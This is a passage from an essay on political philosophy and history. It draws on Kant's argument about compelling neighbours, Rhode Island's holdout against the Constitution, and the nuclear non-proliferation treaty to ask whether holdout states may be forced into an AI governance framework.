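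Section 8 of the *Science of Right* concludes that if it is possible to own things at all, an owner must be allowed to compel anyone who disputes her claim to enter a civil constitution with her. Anna may therefore force Ben into court, and he may do the same to her, but she may not make him accept her boundary.

Section 41 defines the condition they must enter as one in which everyone can obtain what is due to them, and treats whether a working system of public justice exists as the most important legal question. Section 42 makes entering that condition a duty for people who cannot avoid living side by side. Until they do, Ripstein explains, people who feud "do each other no wrong", since neither side has a settled right for the other to violate. But they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to stay in a condition where nobody's rights are secure. Ben wrongs Anna in particular only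 when she demands that he join her and he resists. Section 44 adds that all this would hold however good and law-loving people were.

The footnote also let the neighbour move away, and Kant meant this seriously. One of the three maxims he adapted from the Roman jurist Ulpian forbids wronging anyone, even if this means avoiding all society. Another requires those who cannot avoid others to enter a society where each can keep what is theirs. A hermit beyond everyone's reach therefore does nothing wrong by staying outside such a society. But the earth is a globe, so people cannot scatter forever. In 1795 Kant already thought that a violation of rights in one place "is felt everywhere."

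Superintelligence may leave people with nowhere to move away to. If a machine built in a basement could endanger the whole planet, everyone on earth is a neighbour in Kant's sense, and a demand to join or leave becomes a demand to join. The island republic could regain the option of leaving only if it could make itself unable to harm others, for example by having no advanced chips.

### Why consent does not matter to the argument

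Ben will object that he never agreed to this. Writers before Kant, such as Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, answered that humanity had once agreed, or would have agreed, to divide the earth among private owners. Ripstein rejects both versions on Kant's behalf. People in the distant past could bind Ben only if they had authority over him, and that authority is what is in dispute. A hypothetical agreement also fails, because nobody may force a man to do something merely because he would have agreed to it. Nor may Anna and her friends force Ben into an arrangement because it benefits him, so Kant and Nozick agree about the neighbourhood with the public address system.

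Kant also thinks consent cannot found a state. To consent is to give someone else a right, much as a contract does, and such rights are fully enforceable only in the civil condition, which the consent was supposed to create. Requiring everyone's agreement before anyone could own land would also put each person at the mercy of all the others, since a single refusal could keep the meadow out of use. Locke sees a refusal as a free person declining an offer, but Kant sees it as an attempt to be the one person who decides which laws apply to him. Ripstein concludes that nobody could have a right to be bound only by laws they agree with, because such a right would be inconsistent with everyone else's freedom.

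Kant still uses consent to test what the law may contain. He defines lawful freedom as the right to obey only those laws to which one could have consented. He thinks hereditary nobility fails this test, because a whole people would never agree to put birth ahead of merit. A conscientious holdout can therefore object to a law on the grounds that nobody could have agreed to it, but not merely on the grounds that she didn't agree to it herself.

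This protection is limited. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, read Kant's constitution as largely procedural. On this reading, the innate right to freedom generally gives courts no power to overturn legislation on its merits, except in rare cases of egregious injustice. Kant also denied subjects any right to resist their ruler. Ben would get a judge for his boundary dispute but lose most of his defences against a bad legislature. Someone who thinks governments are more dangerous than neighbours could accept all three of Ripstein's problems and still consider this a poor exchange. Kant has to answer that Ben is not making an exchange, because he had no right to stay out.

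### Whether the argument assumes that people are bad

The legal scholars B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka gave the duty to leave the state of nature a more familiar basis. According to their critics, they read Kant as allowing people to force others under common law as a preventive measure, because everyone must presume their neighbours to be bad. Section 42 does contain a Latin maxim that everyone is presumed bad until they have given security to the contrary. Byrd and Hruschka linked it to Kant's writings on religion, which describe an evil rooted in human nature.

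In *Human Nature and the Right to Coerce in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, Walla (2014) argues that section 42 does not explain why people have a duty to leave the state of nature or why others may force them to. She finds the explanation in the difference between material and formal violations of right. Ben would commit a material violation by taking Anna's hay. Even if he never touches it, he commits a formal violation by remaining in a condition where "Anna's hay" has no settled meaning.

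Ripstein agrees with her conclusion and addresses evidence that seems to count against it. In lectures from 1784, Kant said that people would need no civil society if everyone could be trusted to have the same insight into right and the same good will. By 1797 he was saying the opposite, and Ripstein treats the lectures as a view he had given up. A more general argument for the same side is that Kant recognised only two kinds of practical reason, morality and prudent self-interest, as *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025) points out. Advice based on self-interest holds only as long as following it benefits the person, so it could not support a universal duty to enter the state.

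The island republic might open every data centre to the signatories' cameras and let them verify that it is building nothing dangerous. If the right to compel rests on a presumption of badness, this rebuts the presumption, and the signatories must leave the republic alone. But the cameras change little if the right rests on the structure of law, because the republic alone still decides whether to keep them running. The structural reading fits the text of 1797 better, especially section 44. It is also much harder on peaceful holdouts, who could never earn an exemption by good behaviour.

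*Sanctions and Coercion* (2025) makes the position harsher still by arguing that Kant asked when people may not coerce each other, rather than when they may. Coercion needs a justification only where it invades a person's protected sphere, and someone who violates other people's rights is to that extent outside that sphere. If staying outside the law is itself such a violation, those who compel a holdout to enter need no justification. The case for compelling holdouts therefore depends largely on whether Walla's formal violation is really a wrong. People who have lived beside each other for generations without a state, settling quarrels by custom, might reasonably deny that it is.

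Capps and Rivers move even further from psychology. Kant spoke of a "principle" of public right in earlier writings and lectures, but in 1797 he called it a "postulate", a word he also used for beliefs such as free will that reason must presuppose. On their reading, people must presuppose the idea of a just legal order to recognise statutes and courts as law rather than organised force. People still owe one another a duty to enter such an order, and they may enforce it. Real legal systems, however flawed, are attempts to put the idea into practice. It seems to follow that Ben must submit to the mediocre court that exists instead of waiting for a good one. This makes Kant's argument applicable to real courts, but it also creates a presumption in favour of whoever already runs them.

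### Why this state, and why me?

In his best-known objection, Simmons accepts nearly all of the argument so far. His essay *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) distinguishes showing that it is good to have a state from showing that a particular state has the right to rule a particular person. Suppose a northern and a southern kingdom border the valley, each with honest judges. Kant has shown that Anna and Ben need a common court, but not that it should be the northern one. If northern bailiffs arrive, Ben can ask why he must obey them when he would rather join the south or found a small republic with Anna. He can also ask why he in particular must obey anyone, when he has made no promise and taken nothing of anyone else's.

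In *Boundaries of Authority* (2016), Simmons adds the objection that if all that matters is whether people live under just laws, a well-run country could annex a slightly less well-run neighbour without wronging the neighbour's citizens.

Kantians reply that nearness determines which institutions a person must join. Jeremy Waldron's *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) takes from Kant the idea that people must share institutions with those they are most likely to come into conflict with. Ben needs a court that can also bind Anna, so he cannot satisfy his duty by joining a distant state whose judges she ignores. Once a reasonably just system is running in the valley, anyone who sets up a second one brings back the original problem, because there are again two claims to final authority and nobody to decide between them. Kantians also deny that Ben is being singled out, since the law makes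 the same demand of everyone in the valley and he is the one asking for special treatment.

Kant's argument for compelling a neighbour does not justify annexation, because the citizens of the weaker country already live in a civil condition. He compares a state to a tree with its own roots, and says that grafting it onto another state turns a moral person into a thing.

The replies explain well why a single resident cannot opt out of a working legal system. They explain borders less well, since people in a frontier town may have more disputes with foreigners across the river than with fellow citizens a thousand kilometres away. They also depend on a system already running, so they are little help when two or more are competing to be first. A framework enforced by transformative AI would probably start in that position, perhaps with American and Chinese versions competing. The winner could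 then truthfully tell the island republic that no other enforcer exists, but its only answer to "why this one?" would be that it won a contest in which the republic had no part.

### States that may stay out, and peoples nobody may colonise

Kant thinks one person may compel another to live under common law, but he says that states may not force another state under a wider constitution. He does accept that nations injure each other merely by living side by side without law, and that each may demand that the others join it in something like a civil constitution. But he recommends a voluntary alliance for peace, which has no coercive laws over its members and grows as more republics join. His preliminary articles also forbid any state to interfere by force in another's constitution, and he points out that a bad example set by one free person does not injure another.

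The essay gives several reasons of unequal strength. One is that states do not want to give up their independence. Unwillingness cannot be enough to rule out compulsion, because Ben was unwilling too and Kant thought Anna could compel him anyway. Another is that a single world state would merge the nations whose relations the law was supposed to govern, which sounds more like a point about words than about right. Kant also feared that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so that a universal monarchy would end in a "soulless despotism" and then in anarchy. This was a serious practical objection in 1795, but it depends on the weakness of distant officials. AI enforcement might remove that weakness, in which case the despotism could last.

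Kant's best reason against forcing a state under a larger one is that the state already has a lawful constitution, and force would break up the civil condition its people share, whereas Ben in the valley has no law to lose. Ripstein adds that the need for a full civil condition comes from acquired rights, such as Anna's right to a meadow she is not standing on, and not from a person's innate right over her body. He notes that Kant concludes only that nations must bring their disputes before a court. This makes sense if a state's territory is more like a body than a meadow, so that states need a judge but no legislature or police above them. The comparison is less convincing when states claim fishing grounds, distant islands or places in orbit, which look very much like meadows.

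Kant was not entirely settled on this. He wrote that the only rational way for states to leave lawlessness is to accept public coercive laws and form a growing state of nations. He called an alliance of states only a "negative surrogate", accepted because states refuse what is correct in theory. Many readers have therefore cited him in support of a world federation. Capps and Rivers disagree and think his actual position was a rather loose confederation of republics, which is also closer to the present international order.

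Colonies are a harder case for the argument. Kant describes with horror how European traders treated America, parts of Africa and the Spice Islands as belonging to nobody, because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. He thinks China and Japan were wise to restrict such visitors. In his view, a stranger has a right to arrive and offer to trade without being attacked, but not to settle. In sections 15 and 62 of the 1797 book, he rejects the excuse that founding colonies by force brings lawless peoples into a civil condition. He sees it as a veil for injustice that would sanction any means to a good end. He says Europeans need a contract to settle on land that herders and hunters use, and the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance of what they are signing away.

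Kant regarded some of these peoples as having no state, so he cannot protect them on the same grounds as France. Without some other ground, the prohibition contradicts the footnote. The most plausible explanation is that compulsion is permitted only between people who, as Kant puts it, cannot avoid living side by side. The settlers could have stayed at home, and they could always move away, so they cannot claim that their new neighbours were unavoidable. Kant does not spell this out, but it makes the two positions consistent.

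The same reasoning applies to the two-rule framework, though its supporters may not like the conclusion. Companies and governments in the leading AI countries, rather than the republic itself, made the republic everybody's neighbour by developing a technology that a small state might one day use to endanger the world. To that extent they resemble the settlers more than they resemble Anna, and they have a weaker claim than hers to insist that the republic either join them or get out of the way.

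Ripstein notes that Kant still allowed nations without a common judge to defend themselves against apparent aggression, and even against aggression they only anticipate. The signatories might therefore have the right to stop the republic from building a superintelligence, but not to make it a member, tax it or legislate for it. However, the republic has the same right to defend itself. It may sincerely regard a worldwide army of machines as the greater threat, and there is no common judge to rule that either side is wrong.

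### Whether an AI enforcer could be a public authority

Anna may force Ben only to enter a condition where public law governs them both, not to obey her. Whether holdouts may be forced into a framework therefore depends on whether its enforcer would be a public authority or just a very strong private party. Neither Kant nor Ripstein's chapter addresses this question about machines, so what follows is an inference from their account.

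Ripstein holds that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, and Nozick held the same view of his protective agency. So a contract between an AI company and its billion users gives the company no authority over anyone else, however well it behaves.

A state's legislature can speak for its own citizens, but when it makes rules for the island republic, it is one party giving orders to another. Adding more states doesn't change this by itself. Section 9 of the *Science of Right* says that if everyone in the world except one person willed that he give up a possession, their will would still be one-sided. A framework signed by every country but one is in the same position. The signatories could make their will a common one only by including the republic among the lawmakers, where a majority might outvote it but could not legislate without its participation.

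Ripstein observes that members may leave a merely voluntary society when their purposes change, so its rules have no genuine authority even over them. If the framework is a treaty with an exit clause, it is such a society, and it can hardly have more authority over a state that never signed. A world legislature with no exit would have that authority, but Kant denies that anyone may force states into one. The framework's founders can therefore persuade the republic to join or defend themselves against it, but Kant's principles may allow them nothing else.

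Having an AI enforce a law does not by itself create the authority to compel people to obey it. If a dominant power writes the constitution and its own AI enforces it, one party makes the law, judges violations and punishes them. Kant defines despotism as a state arbitrarily carrying out laws it has given itself, and he separates the powers for that reason. Even an incorruptible AI would be enforcing a law that most of the people subject to it did not help make.

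An AI could more plausibly serve as the executive alone. A legislature representing all the peoples under the framework, including holdouts, would write the rules, and a court that neither the AI nor its makers controlled would decide disputes. Solving the three problems with Anna's claim does not require human police. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* gives some reason for caution, because it reads Kant as holding that no mechanism can guarantee justice without morally decent people in power. But Kant also wrote in 1795 that good institutions could produce lawful conduct even in "a nation of devils", if the devils were rational. If the first view is right, the character of those who can instruct the AI matters as much as its design.

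Founders could object that no existing state would pass such a test, since most began in conquest. Kant conceded in an appendix to the essay on peace that in practice lawful government can be expected to begin only with force, and that public right comes afterwards. An enforcer that began as one company's private army might likewise become a public authority later. But Kant could tolerate such beginnings because he expected states to reform gradually until they became true republics. Lock-in would rule out such reform, because the AI would prevent anyone from changing the text the founders had fixed, and the people under the framework could never make it a law of their own.

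## Rhode Island, 1787 to 1790: a founding that one state refused

The United States Constitution began with votes, although Kant thought that in practice lawful government begins with force. By the end of 1789, elected conventions in twelve of the thirteen states had ratified the Constitution. Rhode Island, the smallest state in area, was still holding out on 18 May 1790, when the Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. Its convention ratified on 29 May, by 34 votes to 32.

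### The rule that needed everyone

Under the Articles of Confederation, the states' first constitution, Congress could not levy taxes, and every state legislature had to approve any amendment. In 1781 Congress proposed a five per cent duty on imports to pay debts from the war with Britain. Every state except Rhode Island agreed to it. In *Six Letters to Rhode Island* (1782–83), Thomas Paine urged the state to accept the duty but failed to persuade it. According to *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* (Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues, 2013), Americans vilified the state for years afterwards for prolonging the country's economic distress.

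When Congress called a convention in Philadelphia in 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation, Rhode Island's General Assembly refused three times to send delegates. It defended the refusal on principle in *Rhode Island's Reasons for Refusal to Appoint Delegates* (1787). The state's voters (its freemen) chose its delegates to Congress themselves, so the Assembly thought it had no right to appoint others to rewrite the constitution. It quoted the unanimity rule and feared that breaking the compact would ruin everyone. It also pointed out that Rhode Island had granted Congress an import duty and power over trade, but both measures had failed because other states had not done the same.

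The delegates in Philadelphia avoided the veto by providing that the Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among those states. James Madison defended this rule in *The Federalist* (1788), arguing that the old one let a majority in a state with a sixtieth of the country's people decide the fate of all the rest. He thought the states that ratified would have no political tie to any that refused, but that each side would still owe the other justice. The founders therefore broke the Articles' rule for amendments without claiming to govern a state that voted no, so Rhode Island could still refuse to join but could no longer stop the other states from adopting the Constitution.

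### Outside the new union

Many Rhode Islanders wanted to join. In *Letter from Certain Citizens of Rhode Island to the Federal Convention* (1787), Brown, Nightingale and colleagues wrote on behalf of the state's merchants and tradesmen and promised to work for whatever the convention proposed. But the Country party, which drew its support from the farming towns, controlled the government. The legislature put the Constitution to a popular vote in March 1788 instead of calling a ratifying convention, and the freemen rejected it by 2,714 to 238. Many supporters boycotted the vote, especially in the ports of Providence and Newport, so the count exaggerates the opposition, but only two of the thirty towns voted in favour.

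The ninth state ratified that June, and the new government began work in March 1789. Its customs law treated foreign goods that came through Rhode Island like goods from any other country. Rhode Island responded with its own import law, which charged the same duties as Congress, according to an editors' note in the *Papers of John Adams*. North Carolina joined in November 1789, leaving Rhode Island as the only state outside the union.

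Rhode Island had mixed motives for refusing. In 1786 it issued paper money, which lost most of its value, and used this money to pay off its war debts, largely to speculators. The legislature called a ratifying convention only in January 1790, after it had finished paying, which looks like the timing of a strategic holdout. But according to Constituting America's *Rhode Island*, the state's many Quakers were appalled that the Constitution let the import of slaves continue for a time. The convention met in March, drew up a bill of rights and a list of amendments for the towns to consider, and adjourned until 24 May. The town of West Greenwich voted against ratifying even with these changes, which makes it a conscientious holdout by the test of whether a holdout would accept better terms.

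### The trade bill

In the spring, the Senate voted 13 to 8 for a bill that would have banned all goods coming from Rhode Island, by land or water, starting 1 July. Ships from either side could have entered the other's ports only in distress. Anyone who broke the ban would have forfeited ships, carriages, horses and oxen, and risked a $500 fine and six months in prison. The bill also authorised the president to demand $25,000 from the state towards the union's earlier debts.

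Senator William Maclay of Pennsylvania, who voted against the bill, kept a journal of the closed debates. In its chapter *Salaries and Pensions*, he records that the bill's supporters admitted Rhode Island was independent and did not deny that they meant to force it to ratify. He told them they were using the bill as a robber uses a dagger. Ralph Izard of South Carolina, who voted for it, said he would happily accept any "less arbitrary and tyrannical" means that achieved the same end. Maclay also suspected that New York's supporters mainly wanted two more friendly senators for the coming vote on where to put the capital.

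In *John Adams to William Ellery, 19 May 1790*, Vice-President Adams suggested that if the inland towns still refused, the seaports should adopt the Constitution for themselves and ask Congress for protection. On 24 May, the day the convention reassembled in Newport, Providence's town meeting approved a similar plan. If the convention rejected the Constitution or adjourned again, the town's delegates were to protest and then join with Newport and other willing towns in applying to Congress. A resident writing as "Grotius" argued that the people of Rhode Island had never consented to be sovereign apart from the other colonies, so Providence owed the state allegiance only as one of the thirteen.

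Opponents tried to adjourn on 26 May and lost. On the last day, the Portsmouth town meeting told its delegates to ratify and warned them about a stoppage of trade. Middletown withdrew its earlier instructions and ordered its two delegates to vote yes. One then resigned, and a supporter took his place. If both Middletown votes had gone the other way, the Constitution would have lost by 34 to 32.

The convention attached a declaration of rights and asked for 21 amendments, but did not make ratification depend on them. The amendments would have banned standing armies in peacetime, let states recall their senators, required three-quarters of the state legislatures to approve direct taxes, and told Congress to end the import of slaves as soon as possible. Another would have stopped Congress from interfering with paper money already in circulation. The convention also declared that the people could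 take back the powers of government whenever their happiness required it. Quebec later raised the separate question of whether a member may leave a union it has joined.

### Whether the vote counted as consent

In a letter to John Adams of 14 June 1790, Jabez Bowen called the trade bill and the demand for money the "procuring Causes" of ratification. Bowen had voted yes and asked Adams in the same letter to help his son get a government post, so he had reason to flatter the Senate. But Portsmouth's warning about trade supports his account. The bill never became law, because the House of Representatives had not voted on it when news of ratification arrived. The French vice-consul in New York thought the House had deliberately delayed to give the convention time. The threat probably changed few votes, since Portsmouth had favoured ratification before the bill existed, but the margin was only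 two, so a few votes were enough to decide the outcome.

A shopkeeper can press a man to join her club by refusing credit to non-members, which withdraws a benefit, or by threatening to burn down his house, which threatens a harm. Either may change his mind, but usually only the threat of harm makes his agreement worthless. Telling the two apart requires knowing what he would otherwise have had, or was entitled to. Senator Pierce Butler's notes on the trade bill debate record both the view that withdrawing trade did not infringe Rhode Island's sovereignty and the view that civilised countries would call it a declaration of war.

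Supporters of the bill could argue that independent countries choose their own trading partners, and that Rhode Island had no claim to the union's markets while it refused to share the union's burdens. But the Articles had promised the people of each state free trade with the others and had described the union as perpetual. The other twelve states had left that union, and Rhode Island had only declined to follow them. Madison argued that the states had broken the Articles so often that nobody was still bound by them, which would also have ended Rhode Island's claim to free trade under them.

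Even then, the bill went further than withdrawing a benefit. Representative John Page of Virginia proposed treating Rhode Island no worse than any other foreign country, and observed that neighbouring European states did not ban all trade with one another just to stop smuggling. Maclay asked for proof that trade with Rhode Island had hurt the revenue at all. One test of a measure is whether the twelve states would have wanted it even if it could not change Rhode Island's vote. Ordinary border duties pass this test, since they protected the revenue whatever the state decided. A total ban, harsher than anything Congress applied to Britain in 1790, makes sense mainly as a threat. The demand for $25,000 was also a threat, though Rhode Island did owe a share of the war debt. The Senate had set the sum before anyone had settled the accounts.

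The ban would also have hurt people who already supported the Constitution. George Benson, one such supporter in Providence, complained that the earlier restrictions had hurt only those who wanted to join the Union. He looked forward to a ban that would hurt the Constitution's opponents too.

Some members of Congress were ready to go beyond trade measures. Representative Abraham Baldwin of Georgia wrote on 24 May that he had no doubt about "organizing the government over their heads at once". His reasoning resembles Kant's argument about neighbours, because he thought the other states could have left Rhode Island alone if it had been farther away.

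Rhode Island's ratification still expressed some consent. Its freemen had argued about the text for nearly three years, their towns instructed the delegates, and the state could have kept trading with Europe if it had refused. But its ratification is weaker evidence of agreement than the votes of states that ratified under no threat. The island republic could not turn to other markets as Rhode Island could if the framework's members produced nearly everything worth buying. The trade bans in environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol are much narrower than the Senate's ban.

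### What the last signature is worth

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why groups give up unanimity. Under a unanimity rule, nobody has to accept a decision that makes them worse off. Under any weaker rule, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) points out, some people can make others worse off without their consent. But if every vote is necessary, each voter has a monopoly on something the others need.

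Suppose a common import duty would bring the thirteen states a net gain of $130,000 a year, or $10,000 each, but only if all of them agree. Once twelve have signed, the last signature is worth the whole $130,000, because the others get nothing without it. The remaining state could demand $118,000 and still leave each of the others $1,000 better off. Since every state can work this out, each would rather sign last, and the duty may never come into force.

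If any nine states may go ahead, the twelve can collect the duty without the thirteenth. Some goods would avoid the duty by entering through its ports, so the twelve would gain $115,000 between them. The thirteenth state's signature would add only $15,000, so that is the most the state could bargain for.

In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock weigh two costs that a person can expect from any voting rule. One is the cost of decisions that go against her, which falls to zero under unanimity. The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises steeply as unanimity approaches. She should choose the rule with the smallest total, which will vary with the subject. For decisions that could take away her property or basic rights, she may insist on something close to unanimity. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the example of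 some towns where a landowner who wants an exception to the planning rules needs the consent of four-fifths of the neighbours. This is far easier to get than everyone's consent, because if one neighbour asks too much, the landowner can turn to another.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a stronger result about large groups. Suppose a project needs everyone's approval, and each person alone knows what it is worth to her, possibly a negative amount. Under mild conditions, including that these values are independent, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the total gains exceed the total losses. The losers will agree only if someone compensates them, and people who stand to gain can pretend to be losers. In a large group, one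 person's claim hardly affects whether the project goes ahead, so people have little reason to be honest, and the compensation they claim comes to exceed the gains. An AI that could accurately estimate how much each person values the project might remove this obstacle, though it would need a great deal of information about everyone.

### Equal terms and the people they override

If the twelve states offered Rhode Island the full $15,000, they would lose nothing that year, but every state would learn that refusing pays $5,000 more than signing. If all thirteen held out for the same payment, they would demand $195,000 in total, more than the duty brings in.

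A supermajority rule with equal terms removes this reward. The founding states could start without Rhode Island, and it would enter with two senators and the same duties as every other state. Waiting gained it nothing from the union, though it did give the state time to pay off its own debts cheaply. Equal terms still allowed concessions, provided that every state received them. In September 1789 Congress proposed twelve amendments for all the states, ten of which became the Bill of Rights, and Rhode Island's convention recommended eleven of the twelve. Such changes can satisfy a conscientious holdout without rewarding a strategic one, although a holdout can also phrase a private demand in general terms. The amendment on paper money, for example, applied to every state but suited Rhode Island particularly well.

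A supermajority rule is troubling because it overrides sincere objections as well as bargaining ploys. A Quaker who would not join a union that imported slaves was objecting on principle, not bargaining for concessions, and making his vote unnecessary did not answer his objection. Buchanan and Tullock justify such rules by what a rational person would choose in advance, which is only hypothetical consent.

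The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) replies that unanimity cannot protect everyone either, because some vulnerability to other people's authority seems inescapable. While Rhode Island's veto stood, the other states had to keep a penniless Congress that they had voted to change. This is a good reason to let a large majority go ahead without a holdout, but letting the majority govern the holdout as well needs a further argument. The nine-state rule only let the majority go ahead, whereas a worldwide framework that bound every country once enough had signed would also let it govern the holdouts.

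## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: states outside the nuclear treaty

The Constitution bound only the states that ratified it, and the same rule applies to treaties. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The state must accept a duty expressly and in writing (Article 35), but its consent to a right is presumed until it indicates otherwise (Article 36). Once it has accepted a duty, the parties can normally change that duty only with its agreement (Article 37).

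Drafters of AI agreements have taken the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a model. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed that it does.

### How outsiders become bound anyway

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to become custom and so bind states that never signed the treaty. This happens when states generally follow the rule because they believe the law requires it. India has not joined the Vienna Convention either, but the convention's rules on outsiders apply to India as custom.

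A state can exempt itself from a rule of customary international law by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is forming, as a "persistent objector". Later objections do not count, so a state founded after the rule has formed cannot use this exemption. No state can exempt itself from a few fundamental norms, such as the ban on genocide. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons has not become customary law binding states outside the treaty. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. Even if the ban did become customary law, India could point to objections going back to the 1960s.

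The United Nations Charter goes further than custom. Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as is necessary for peace and security. The jurist Hans Kelsen read this as binding non-members directly, while others read it only as an instruction to the UN. The dispute matters little in practice now that almost every state is a member, but the clause resembles a minimal framework that claims authority over holdouts from the start.

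UN membership gives the Security Council much more power over these states. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above their other treaties. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, Chapter VII lets it order sanctions or authorise force. It can therefore impose on India or North Korea a duty from a treaty they reject. Both consented to the institution when they joined, but not to each later decision. The Council cannot do the same to its five permanent members, because each can veto its decisions.

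Some lawyers also believe that certain treaties bind all states, including those that never signed, especially treaties that fix the status of a territory or waterway. In 1920, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that Sweden could rely on an 1856 agreement to keep the Åland Islands unfortified, although Sweden had not signed it. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared drafts of the Vienna Convention, proposed an article on such treaties in 1964, but his colleagues left it out. Åland is also a weak precedent for imposing obligations on non-signatories, because Sweden was claiming a benefit.

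The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) is the best authority for the idea that most states can create something the rest must recognise. Members of Lehi, a Zionist armed group, had killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, before Israel joined the UN. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring a claim against a non-member state. The Court answered that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create an organisation that legally existed whether or not each outside state recognised it. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a commentary on the opinion, points out that this went beyond the Charter's articles. Israel paid the UN $54,628 in compensation in 1950.

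The Court did not quite contradict Kant's view that even a nearly universal will is one-sided. It held that a non-member state had to accept the UN as a claimant, but the duty to protect a mediator from murder did not come from a vote of the UN's members. Similarly, the signatories to the two-rule framework might create an enforcer that the island republic had to deal with as a legal body, but they could not give it the power to make new laws for the republic.

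### Consent obtained by force

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. This rule would not have covered the threat to Rhode Island, whose opponents threatened to cut off its trade. At the conference that adopted the Convention, nineteen states, mostly from Asia and Africa, proposed that economic and political pressure should count too. Western governments objected that almost any hard bargain might then be void. The nineteen states withdrew the proposal, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

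An enforcer that surrounded the island with armed drones until it signed would therefore get an invalid signature, while one that stopped selling it medicines might get a valid one. This distinction is easy to apply, but it poorly measures how free the republic was to refuse. Article 52 also does not void a peace treaty that states impose on an aggressor by lawful force, so a treaty's validity can depend on who was entitled to use force.

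### The bargain of 1968

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

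In return, these members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that have the technology. Their neighbours make the same promise to them. Under Article VI, all members, including the five nuclear powers, commit to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline.

The treaty's cut-off date for counting as a nuclear power is fixed, and any amendment requires the approval of all five nuclear powers. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the cut-off, so it can join only by giving up its weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

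### India and Pakistan

India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992, its members refused to sell reactors and fuel to any country that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, except the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty. The suppliers thus withheld trade from India without claiming authority over it.

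India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. American law required sanctions on both, so the United States cut aid, stopped arms sales and opposed World Bank loans to them. In Resolution 1172, the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests and demanded that the two countries stop testing. It also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons, urged them to join the NPT without conditions, and noted that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

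The Council did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. The resolution only urged the two countries to join the treaty, so they had no duty to do so. It is less clear whether the demand to stop testing was binding, because the International Court had advised in 1971 that a Council decision can be binding without Chapter VII if its wording and context show that the Council intended it to be. India rejected the resolution. Both countries announced moratoriums on testing, but neither joined the treaty or gave up its weapons.

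Ten years later, the Suppliers Group made an exception for India. The United States had promoted the deal since 2005, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China, and it pressed reluctant members such as Austria and Ireland to agree. India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, maintain its moratorium and tighten its export controls. It kept its weapons and could use the other eight reactors as it liked.

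The exception helped bring more of India's reactors under inspection, which isolation had failed to do. But it also gave India access to nuclear trade that countries such as South Africa had gained by giving up their weapons, which made signing the treaty look like a mistake. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, had confessed in 2004 to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China still kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

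### A law for every state

The discovery of Khan's network also helped produce UN Security Council Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to deny help to terrorists, smugglers and other non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to outlaw such activities and control dangerous materials. These duties bind India, Pakistan and Israel without requiring them to join the NPT or disarm.

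India told the Council that it would not accept outside rules on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Critics objected more broadly that the Charter's drafters gave the Council power to deal with particular threats, not to legislate for the world without a time limit. Supporters replied that a treaty would have taken years and left gaps for smugglers. The duties the Council imposed overlapped with what India already wanted, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005 while still objecting to the way the Council had acted.

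A similar resolution could order every state to stop private companies from building a superintelligence. The island republic would have to comply if it belonged to the UN, even if it had refused the two-rule framework. A resolution restraining governments would be much harder to pass, because the permanent members include the two leading AI powers. They could also exempt themselves from any rule they imposed on the republic.

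### Israel's silence

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the NPT as long as Israel did not reveal or test its weapons. The arrangement let American governments avoid applying their own non-proliferation laws to an ally.

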